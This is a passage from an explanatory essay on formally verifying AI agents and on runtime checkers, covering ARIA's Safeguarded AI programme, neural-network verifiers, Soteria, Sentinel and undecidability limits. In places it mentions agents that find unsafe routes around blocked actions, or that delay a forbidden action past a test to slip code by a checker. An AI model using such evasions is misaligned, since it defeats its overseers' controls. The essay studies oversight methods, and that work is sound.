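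The proof may still have been well worth having. If the decision software had previously made a mistake in one encounter out of 1,000, the robot would have had about 1.1 violations a day. Removing those mistakes eliminates roughly nine tenths of the violations. After that, more work on the proof would not help, so the developers should improve the robot's perception.

A second sensor reduces violations much less if it tends to fail in the same conditions as the first. If it also misses one person in 10,000, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, both miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. At 1,000 encounters a day, that is once in about 274 years. But some conditions, such as smoke or an unusual posture, may cause both sensors to miss a person. If the second sensor fails in just 1% of the cases where the first one does, the robot violates the norm about once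 in 1,000 days, which is about 100 times as often as a proof that assumed independence would imply.

The error rate also has to come from tests. By the calculation used earlier, we would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

### Proving safety against an explicit model of the world

Some researchers want to extend the proof to the consequences of an agent's actions. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to control AI that is much more capable than people, since no amount of intelligence allows a system to do what is mathematically impossible. David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

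- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

This partly answers Jilk, because the specification can be about injuries or power cuts instead of the agent's choices. The assumptions are also written down in the world model, so critics can inspect them and compare the model's predictions with what happens. A proof covers every action available to the system in the model, so the system's cleverness matters only if the system can exploit something the model leaves out.

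Andrew Dickson raised several objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, not the physical world. The most worrying dangers involve biology and human society, which we cannot model accurately enough. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never produces anything harmful, for example, we would have to know what every possible sequence can do in a human body. Even with a good model, we often cannot measure the starting conditions precisely enough. And a guarantee about a physical device gives little assurance to an outsider who cannot inspect the device and confirm that nobody has altered it.

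Much of this resembles what Barwise and Jilk said earlier. Jilk pointed out that chaotic effects limit prediction even where we know the physics, and that our models of people are far worse than our models of matter.

One reply is that a world model has to include everything that might happen but doesn't have to predict what will. The safe-distance proof for cars, for example, assumes only a limit on how hard the driver in front will brake, without predicting when.

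*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out plans for models that can represent both uncertainty with known probabilities and uncertainty for which nobody can give a reliable probability. A specification could then put an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

However, cautious assumptions can make a proof less useful. Suppose the hospital robot's developers know only that its perception misses between one person in 10,000 and one in 100. The proof has to use the worse figure, which allows ten violations a day. The hospital would probably reject the robot, even though it might be acceptable in practice. Under a model that includes every effect we cannot rule out, the DNA machine might be allowed to do almost nothing.

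Another reply is to monitor the world model while the system runs. Ammann proposes checking whether new observations are consistent with the model, and describes systems that pair the main controller with a backup. Monitoring should catch many model errors before they cause harm. But a backup that takes over because the model has failed must be safe in conditions the model did not describe, so its own proof needs weaker assumptions.

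Dickson's point about inspection has no complete answer yet. Ammann agrees that anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Methods from cryptography and supply-chain security may help, but adapting them will take further work.

The replies seem convincing for systems such as cars and power grids, where engineers can set limits that are both safe and useful. They are much weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people or designs new molecules, because nobody knows how to write down all the possible consequences.

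### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director.

The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. It has since changed course, mainly because AI advanced faster than the programme's designers had expected.

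In November 2025 the agency cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialized AI for the project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects will finish. The planners had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. Their plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption the agency now considers false. Ammann also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

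The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. An earlier American programme provides some precedent, as verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

Ammann also plans tools that help people to examine specifications by looking for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples.

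ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results can come quickly. Proofs are also easier there because much of a program's environment is other software, which is easier to describe exactly than a hospital corridor. So before the programme ends in late 2027, the harder part of the original proposal, guarantees about what AI does in the physical world, will get a smaller test than its supporters had planned.

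## Can an agent that was trained rather than programmed be verified?

A proof about a programmed agent can refer to the rules somebody wrote for it, but a trained neural network contains no such rules. It consists of thousands or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and its developers usually can't say what any single number is for. The network is still a mathematical function, so people can prove properties of it if it is small and its inputs have a clear meaning. For large models that process images or text, developers mostly prove properties of the software around the network instead.

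### What a proof about a network covers

A neural-network verifier receives a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the output satisfies the condition for every input in the region, or to find an input for which it doesn't. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a yearly contest between such programs, which gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

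One long-standing set of contest problems uses 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter. One requirement is that a network must not report "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof that a network meets this norm covers every such encounter.

Most verifiers begin with bound propagation. They take the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, the range of each neuron. Many networks use the function ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input *x* and two neurons that both compute ReLU(*x*). Its output is the first minus the second:

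*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The output is always 0. Suppose the norm is that *y* never exceeds 0.5, and *x* lies between 0 and 1. Simple interval bounds then give:

- The first neuron is between 0 and 1.
- The second neuron is between 0 and 1.
- The output is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

These interval bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property, even though it is true. The output could reach 1 only if the first neuron were 1 while the second was 0. This is impossible because both neurons have the same input, but interval bounds do not account for that connection.

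Better verifiers keep track of it with formulas. Since *x* is never negative here, both neurons equal *x*, and the output is *x* − *x* = 0. The problem is harder if *x* ranges from −1 to 1, because the neurons then behave differently on each side of 0. The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, encloses such a neuron between two straight lines. In this range, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and at least α*x*, for any α from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at most

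(*x* + 1)/2 − α*x*

With α = 0, this bound reaches 1. With α = ½, it is ½ for every *x*, which is just enough to prove the norm. The program searches for good values of α. To prove that the output is exactly 0, it can split the region at *x* = 0, because both neurons are 0 when *x* is negative and both equal *x* otherwise.

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds make most splits unnecessary. The first attempts at the collision-avoidance problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

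### How hard the problem is, and how large the networks are

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". We can turn it into a question about a network with one input per variable, using 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, we add the neuron ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Further neurons rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when some remaining input leaves every clause neuron at 0.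 The contest includes 100 problems built in this general way, half of which have a solution. The organizers included them because they know the right answers and can therefore catch verifiers that have bugs.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are even harder to verify in theory. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2026), Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin proved that verification is EXPSPACE-complete for a class of transformers with a simplified form of attention. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. No verifier can be fast on all transformers in this class, but neither result rules out verifying a particular network.

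The networks in the 2026 contest vary enormously in size:

| Problem set | Parameters | Numbers per input | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safe states lead only to safe states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is suitable for the encounter |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
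| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to pixels don't change the label |

The last row makes the results look better than they are, because some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel vary. The contest's image transformers classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, but they had only two or three layers and were far smaller than today's language models.

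The first row is more encouraging. In those problems, a network marks states of a system as safe or unsafe. The verifier examines the network together with the controller and the system's dynamics, and has to prove that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraint and leads to another state marked safe. These are the conditions for an invariant, so training has supplied one that a person would otherwise have to find by hand. But this only works when a few numbers describe everything that matters.

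The network in the proof can also differ from the one that runs. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the results. An input very close to the boundary may therefore break the norm on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues concede that their stricter rules for 2026 make such cases reproducible but don't settle which answer is right.

### Why few norms fit pixels or words

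To verify a network that the pill dispenser uses to detect whether the patient is asleep, someone would have to define the set of all images that show a sleeping patient. Nobody can write that definition, which is why the developers trained a network.

Verifiers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. For example, they prove that the network still classifies one photograph of a sleeping patient as "asleep" if each pixel changes slightly. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the proof must cover about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images. These images all look the same to a person, so the proof does not cover a visibly different photograph, such as one of the patient with a blanket over his face.

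One way to verify a property closer to the norm is to put a second network in front of the trained one to generate its input images from a few meaningful numbers. One set of contest problems does this for a car's camera. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier has to show that the trained network estimates that distance correctly. The input region is then defined in meaningful terms, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

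Verifying a filter for text raises similar problems. The sentence filter in the table is based partly on a legal norm, the EU requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human when someone asks. A separate language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, which the filter classifies as asking this or not. The developers generated rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A proof shows that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly, as a question about whether the chatbot is human. However, other rewordings may fall outside the box, many points inside it correspond to no sentence, and the proof doesn't cover the chatbot's reply.

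### A checker that works for any agent

The alternative is to leave the network unverified and control what it can do, using Jilk's runtime norm checker, which he calls a "deontological governor". It needs a fallback action for every situation, meaning an action that keeps the history permitted whatever input follows. For the ban on consecutive doses, the fallback is simply to wait. In each cycle, the governor does the following:

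1. It receives the action that the agent proposes.
2. It checks whether the action would keep the history permitted, whatever input follows.
3. If so, it carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback.

In both cases the next history is permitted, so by induction every run conforms. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its proposals, so it remains valid even if the developers retrain the network every night or replace it with one that tries to break the norm. Verifying one governor may therefore replace verifying each new agent.

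The argument also requires that the agent can act only through the governor. If the norm is about sleeping patients, the governor still needs correct information about who is asleep.

Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" for agents that learn from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the supervisor uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, whose rules can have exceptions, to work out which actions comply with the norms. The agent then picks the compliant action it rates highest. In their demonstration, an agent had learned to play Pac-Man, where eating ghosts earns points, and the supervisor imposed a "vegan" norm against eating them without retraining the agent. The game supplied the supervisor with the exact position of every ghost. If no move complies, the supervisor chooses the least bad one, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent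 always complies.

A governor that only blocks actions can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but it cannot make the agent do what a norm requires later.

### Soteria: proving the plan before it runs

Language-model agents usually act by calling tools, such as a program that cancels a flight. Tool calls are much easier to write norms about than pixels, because each has a name and a list of inputs. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use this to combine a runtime checker with proofs about plans:

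1. A language model turns a company's written policy into formulas, and people check and correct them. Each tool also gets a contract that states what it needs and what it guarantees.
2. For each request, the agent's language model writes a plan in the form of a small program with branches.
3. The verifier Dafny tries to prove that every tool call fits its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and can try again up to eight times.
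4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call and blocks those that would break a formula. The remaining plan shows the agent how to continue.

In one example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking if they have not yet flown any part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, checks the time and cancels. Dafny rejects the plan before it runs because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

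Verified plans can also include duties that arise later, such as a norm that requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking the write, but Dafny can check that every successful path includes the read.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and found no violations. Alternatives without verified plans broke the rules in at least 7% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a violation and the cost per task were:

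| Tasks | Best alternative | Soteria | Cost without a checker | Cost with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail service | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files, documents and terminal | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The absence of violations is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. While auditing the results, they also corrected some formulas and added missing ones, so a company that deployed the first version would have counted no violations even though some rules were wrong or missing.

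A further experiment shows that the guarantee comes from the monitor. On the airline tasks, a smaller model with unverified plans committed 13 violations. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, and composing them from reusable parts brought it to 12. Only the monitor reduced it to zero, because the agent can depart from even a verified plan. The plans are meant mainly to help the agent finish its task within the rules, but the experiment never ran the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the higher success rate is due to the plans.

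### Lean4Agent and NVIDIA's permission checks

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a proof assistant to an agent's workflow, the list of steps that a developer wants the language model to follow. It describes three layers of checks. The first finds structural errors, such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has set. The second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, much like Hoare's, and proves in Lean that every precondition holds when its step begins. The third examines a completed run to find where it went wrong.

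The second layer assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. This assumption, called LLMExec, resembles the premise of obedience in the hospital example but is weaker, because it requires only that a good result is possible. The proof therefore shows that the instructions fit together, but not that the agent will carry them out. A language model also writes the conditions. The third layer can test the assumption on a particular run, but it relies on another language model's judgement for conditions without a formal definition.

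Such proofs may still be useful for finding bad instructions. On 50 difficult programming problems, workflows that passed the checks did 14.80% better on average than workflows that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the difference was 9.07%.

NVIDIA's approach concerns what an agent has permission to do. Its OpenShell software runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a separate program checks requests to outside services. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes a "policy prover" that either shows that an agent's permissions stay within the operator's limits or finds a specific action that exceeds them. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the solver technology behind such checks. The basic question is whether any action *a* satisfies

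Allowed(*a*) ∧ ¬WithinLimits(*a*)

If the solver proves that none does, the permissions are within the limits, however many different requests they cover.

The prover can save people from reviewing every change. When the sandbox refuses a request, the agent can propose a narrow extension of its permissions. According to the developer zredlined (2026), the system approves the proposal in about a second if the prover finds no new risk, and otherwise sends it to a person with the evidence. In November, Raman (2026) explained in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA was adopting Cedar partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning a program can always reach an answer.

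A proof about an agent's permissions doesn't show whether the agent will use them well. An agent permitted to e-mail customers can still send a customer the wrong document, and no comparison of policies will reveal the mistake.

### Violations that the checker cannot see

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies mistakes of this kind. In one case, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet" that only managers and the personnel department may see. Neither the file's name nor the request reveals the restriction, so the agent shares the file.

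The benchmark has 60 risky cases and 60 similar but safe ones. Each of five language models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. These rates are high partly by design, because the researchers hid the relevant facts and told the models to get things done without unnecessary questions. Adding the general rules to the instructions reduced violations from 286 to 122 across the 300 risky runs, though the models still had no information about which documents and people the rules applied to.

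Wu and Gong then built a checker called Sentinel, which has a map of the organization's people, documents and projects. Suppose an agent reads an internal financial report and later e-mails a summary to an outside partner. Sentinel records which documents the agent has read. Before the e-mail goes out, it makes a temporary copy of the map and adds a flow of information from each of those documents to the recipient. One of its seven rules forbids a flow from an internal document to an outsider, so it blocks the e-mail.

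Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no mistakes if its map is complete and its rules express the policy correctly. In the main test the map was complete, but Sentinel still missed 37 violations and raised five false alarms in 599 runs. These errors do not contradict the theorem, because the rules did not cover every case. For 10 of the missed violations, Sentinel asked for clarification, which the researchers did not count as stopping the violation.

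In a separate experiment, where Sentinel caught every violation with a complete map, they removed people and documents at random:

| Share of the map remaining | Violations caught, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

Removing just the outside contact with the most connections lowered the catch rate by 23.3 percentage points. The proof about Sentinel's algorithm is equally valid in every row, but its assumptions about the environment are not, and a company could not tell from the theorem that its records were out of date. Sentinel also checks only tool calls, so an agent could reveal the financial report in an ordinary reply to the user.

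### What blocking costs

A checker could handle missing information by blocking every action that involves an unknown person or document. It would miss fewer violations but stop more legitimate work. Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a long task. If a checker wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, independently of one another, an agent that needs 50 actions has only about a 61% chance of finishing without a wrongful block. With 200 actions, the chance falls to 13%.

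Blocking can also do harm that the norm doesn't mention. If the dispenser's checker misclassifies a patient in pain as asleep, it withholds a drug the patient needs. An agent may cancel a customer's old flight before the checker blocks the new booking. Cancelling and rebooking might be a reasonable plan, but stopping halfway leaves the customer worse off than doing nothing. Checking the whole plan in advance, as Soteria does, should prevent some of these cases.

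An agent whose unsafe actions are correctly blocked may still fail to complete its task safely. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review a study in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding rests on one study.

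Soteria's results suggest that good planning can reduce this drawback but not always remove it. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of the tasks with files, documents and a terminal when nothing checked its actions, but broke a rule in most of those it finished. With Soteria it finished 18.6%, all within the rules. An operator would gain some safe completions and lose more unsafe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the rules protect something important or are merely too strict.

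## Are there agents and norms that no method of proof can settle?

Computability theory, which studies what programs can do in principle, shows that no single program can answer certain questions for every agent. More time or a better strategy can't remove this limit, though either may help a prover that has run for a week without an answer. Jilk concluded that no general automated procedure for verifying agents can exist, but left room for proof by hand. After some repairs, the mathematics supports the conclusion about automated procedures, but it doesn't show that people can do better than machines.

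### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could do this. We could then write a program G that takes another program's code and uses D to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if D predicts that the program stops, and stops if D predicts that it runs forever. When we give G its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

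Whether an agent follows its norms is an undecidable question, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. For any program M, we can build a pill dispenser that runs one more step of M in each cycle and gives no dose until M stops. After that, it gives a dose in every cycle. The dispenser therefore breaks the ban on consecutive doses if and only if M stops. A program that could decide conformance for every dispenser would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

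Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this. It is about what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, if any. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. (Properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, can be easy to check.) The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider a program that never produces any output, and suppose it lacks the property. If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.
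2. Choose a program Q that has the property.
3. For any program M and input *w*, write a new program that first runs M on *w* and, if M stops, does whatever Q would do.
4. If M stops, the new program computes the same thing as Q, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program never produces any output, so it lacks the property.
5. Deciding the property would therefore decide whether M stops.

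### Does Jilk's proof work?

Jilk proved that if a norm is viable and forbids at least one history, no program can decide for every policy whether it conforms to the norm. He describes one policy that conforms and one that doesn't, and then applies Rice's theorem.

The weak point in Jilk's argument is the policy that conforms to the norm. Rice's theorem is about programs, so some program must be able to carry out this policy. At each permitted history, the policy picks an action that stays permitted whatever input follows, but because Jilk's definition of a viable norm is flawed, there may be no such action. For example, the earlier norm of giving a dose exactly when the patient is about to ask for one is viable by his definition, yet no policy conforms to it. A program that answers "no" for every policy is therefore always right, so conformance with this norm is decidable after all.

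Even if a safe action always exists, a program may be unable to find it. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the norm is "in cycle *k*, give a dose if program *k* stops, and otherwise wait". This norm permits exactly one action in each cycle, whatever the patient does. But a dispenser that obeyed it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the answer to whether a given program obeys the norm is again always "no".

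Both norms are artificial, and the theorem is easily repaired by requiring that at least one program conforms to the norm. Such a program exists if there are finitely many actions and inputs, a program can check whether any given history is permitted, and every permitted history has a next action that keeps it permitted whatever input comes next. A program can then find a safe action by trying them all. The ban on consecutive doses meets these conditions, so Jilk's conclusion holds for it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents in a similar way, by treating the whole interaction between agent and environment as one computation.

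Jilk's theorem also covers agents that freeze and never choose an action. If we consider only agents that always act, some norms become easy to check. For example, we can check "wait in the first cycle" by running the agent for one cycle. The ban on consecutive doses is undecidable even for these agents, because the dispenser that runs M always acts.

### Does hand proof escape the limit?

Jilk is right that his theorem doesn't rule out hand proof, but it doesn't rule out automated proof either. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols that a kernel can check. A program could generate every possible string, starting with the shortest, and have the kernel check each one. It would eventually find any proof of conformance that a person could formalize. This program would be far too slow to use in practice, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100, and real provers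 search far more selectively.

The theorem rules out a procedure that always ends with the right answer, yes or no. People don't have one either.

Some conforming agents also have no proof at all in a given formal system. Suppose that a system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and that it contains a proof for every dispenser that always acts and obeys the ban on consecutive doses. For any dispenser that always acts, we could then run two searches in parallel:

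- One goes through all formal proofs, looking for a proof that the dispenser conforms.
- The other tries every sequence of inputs, starting with the shortest, looking for two doses in a row.

One of the searches would always succeed, because any violation shows up after finitely many cycles. Together they would decide conformance, which is impossible. So at least one dispenser obeys the ban, but the system contains no proof that it does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same kind of parallel search and also shows how to construct a safe program that the system can't prove safe.

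The dispenser can be built to wait in each cycle and check whether one more string is a proof, in system S, that this very dispenser conforms. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If it finds such a proof, it gives two doses in a row. That would make the proof wrong, which cannot happen if S is sound. So S contains no such proof, and the dispenser waits forever.

This argument is itself a hand proof that the dispenser conforms. It assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself, but if we add that assumption as an axiom, a machine can find the same proof in the stronger system. The stronger system has its own dispenser whose conformance it cannot prove, and a person would need another assumption to prove that this one conforms. People would have a lasting advantage over machines only if no program could generate all the assumptions that people can rightly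 accept. That is a much stronger claim than any in Jilk's paper.

Pérez-Acle also gives a less contrived example, based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A dispenser checks one even number per cycle and waits, but if it finds an exception, it gives a dose in every later cycle. It conforms to the norm if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. There are no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸, so at one cycle per second the dispenser would obey the norm for at least 63 billion years, whether or not anyone could prove that it always will.

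The lack of a known proof doesn't mean that no proof exists. One can restate the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about every whole number and build a similar dispenser around it. Nobody could have certified that dispenser in October 2026, but it was possible a month later because Claude had proved the hypothesis.

### Agents built to be provable

These theorems are about all possible agents, but developers choose which agents to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, stress that the problem is undecidable only for an arbitrary AI system. They recommend starting with components that have been proved to conform and combining them in ways that preserve conformance, which can produce an unlimited number of systems that provably conform.

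A gatekeeper that decides which programs may run doesn't have to classify every program correctly either. As Pérez-Acle points out, it only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux kernel, for example, admits small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs, and their authors have to rewrite them. A hospital could also refuse any dispenser that comes without a proof.

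Ordinary programs rarely cause this difficulty. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% of those whose behaviour could be determined were unsafe, and all of these performed the forbidden action within 128 steps. Random programs are a poor guide to code written by an AI agent that may try to get it past a checker, because the agent can easily delay the forbidden action until after the test. A gatekeeper that requires a proof of safety would reject such a program.

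### Finite machines are decidable, but at what cost?

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. Melo and colleagues note that if a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, a program can decide conformance by checking all 2^*L* inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, which gives about 10⁷³⁹⁸ inputs. They suggest keeping systems to a more tractable size, such as 2⁸⁰ cases, but checking them all at a billion cases per second would take 38 million years.

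Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output while the system runs and replace any that breaks the norm, much as Jilk's runtime norm checker does. This works only if the system produces an output. A language model's single reply can have a length limit, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may never finish, so Melo and colleagues would also limit the total number of steps.

Guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable for inputs of fixed length, but not when there are infinitely many possible inputs, so their general claim is too strong. For example, the dispenser that runs M always chooses its next action in finite time, yet whether it ever gives consecutive doses is undecidable.

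A time limit makes the question decidable, since a checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than running the program in this way on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this before the limit, the prediction is wrong.

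A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, so verifying it can take an enormous amount of time. If its program receives no further input, about twice the machine's memory is enough to verify it, although Melo and colleagues suggest that verifying one computer takes a much larger one. Half of the verifier's memory holds the simulated machine, and the other half counts up to 2^*m* steps, after which the machine must have repeated a state.

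These are worst cases. The proof about the electronic lock takes a few lines no matter how much memory the rest of the dispenser has, because it doesn't check the states one by one.

### Is it impossible to contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to argue that no program can reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a program that runs another program T and then harms people. Because it does harm if and only if T halts, no checker can decide for every program whether it will do harm. They then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that containing it is also impossible.

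The result about arbitrary programs is correct, but the step to superintelligence is not convincing. An agent that can run any program doesn't have to act on the result. Suppose the pill dispenser lets patients run any program on its computer, but the motor still works only through the lock. No checker can predict for every program whether it will stop, yet we can prove that the dispenser never gives consecutive doses.

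Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs. They consider it useless for superintelligence, partly because such a system would be written in a language that can express any computation. Such a language allows people to write programs that can't be verified, but it doesn't force them to. C can also express any computation, and the seL4 kernel, which is written in C, has been verified.

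Their definition of containment is also strict, because it requires blocking harmful actions while allowing all others. A cautious system that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't meet this definition but may still keep people safe. They say that in practice we would have to accept some errors when judging whether a machine is harmful. A checker could also sometimes decline to answer and block the action.

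"Busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, illustrate the difficulty. In 2021, everyone expected about 40 five-state machines to run forever, but no one had yet proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof checked in Coq, now called Rocq. Whether a program stops is undecidable in general, but people and computers solved these instances one by one.

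In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites this paper and similar results to argue that nobody can guarantee that AI will behave well in open-ended conditions. However, Großmann cautions that the verification results concern the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Two impossibility claims from 2026

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. A program can check one finite machine, but a general guarantee would have to cover all possible finite configurations. By a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can have all three of these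 properties:

- soundness: it never approves a system that violates its specification;
- completeness: it approves every system that conforms;
- tractability: it always finishes in a reasonable time.

This holds for a verifier that must handle every possible specification. A developer usually has one specification, and can sometimes prove it for systems of every size. The motorway proof by Loos and colleagues, for example, covers any number of cars. Developers can also give up completeness, as the Linux verifier does, and keep the other two.

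Pérez-Acle's theorem is about evidence. A gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and each verdict must come with finite evidence that a machine can check. The theorem shows which verdicts such evidence can support in every case where they are true:

| Norm | Can evidence establish every violation? | Can evidence establish every case of conformance? |
|---|---|---|
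| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program was given | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A forbidden action is visible once it happens, but a program that hasn't performed one yet may still do so later. When the norm is to keep a secret, even a violation can be impossible to confirm, because if one version of the report is longer so far, the other may be different or may only be slower. Similarly, a request that hasn't been answered may still get an answer. So for some norms, some agents' violations cannot be proved.

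The "finite" in the paper's title is a little misleading. Even an infinite rulebook would not help if a program could generate its rules, because the obstacle is that a machine must be able to check the evidence. The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory and can express any computation.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write norms that evidence can establish conformance if the norm requires something the agent visibly does and cannot undo. For example, a record of the self-test permanently establishes conformance to "Run a self-test before giving the first dose". This advice is useful for audits and approvals, but many of the norms people care about most require that an agent never do something, and rewording them cannot change that.

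### Agents that build successors

If an agent can build other agents or rewrite itself, its norm should also cover what it builds. Jilk points out that such a norm would have to permit building exactly those successors that conform, and no program can decide which ones do. The norm then becomes undecidable, so a runtime checker can't enforce it.

One remedy is to permit only successors that come with a machine-checked proof. The checker can always determine whether the proof is valid, but it will reject some successors that would have behaved well.

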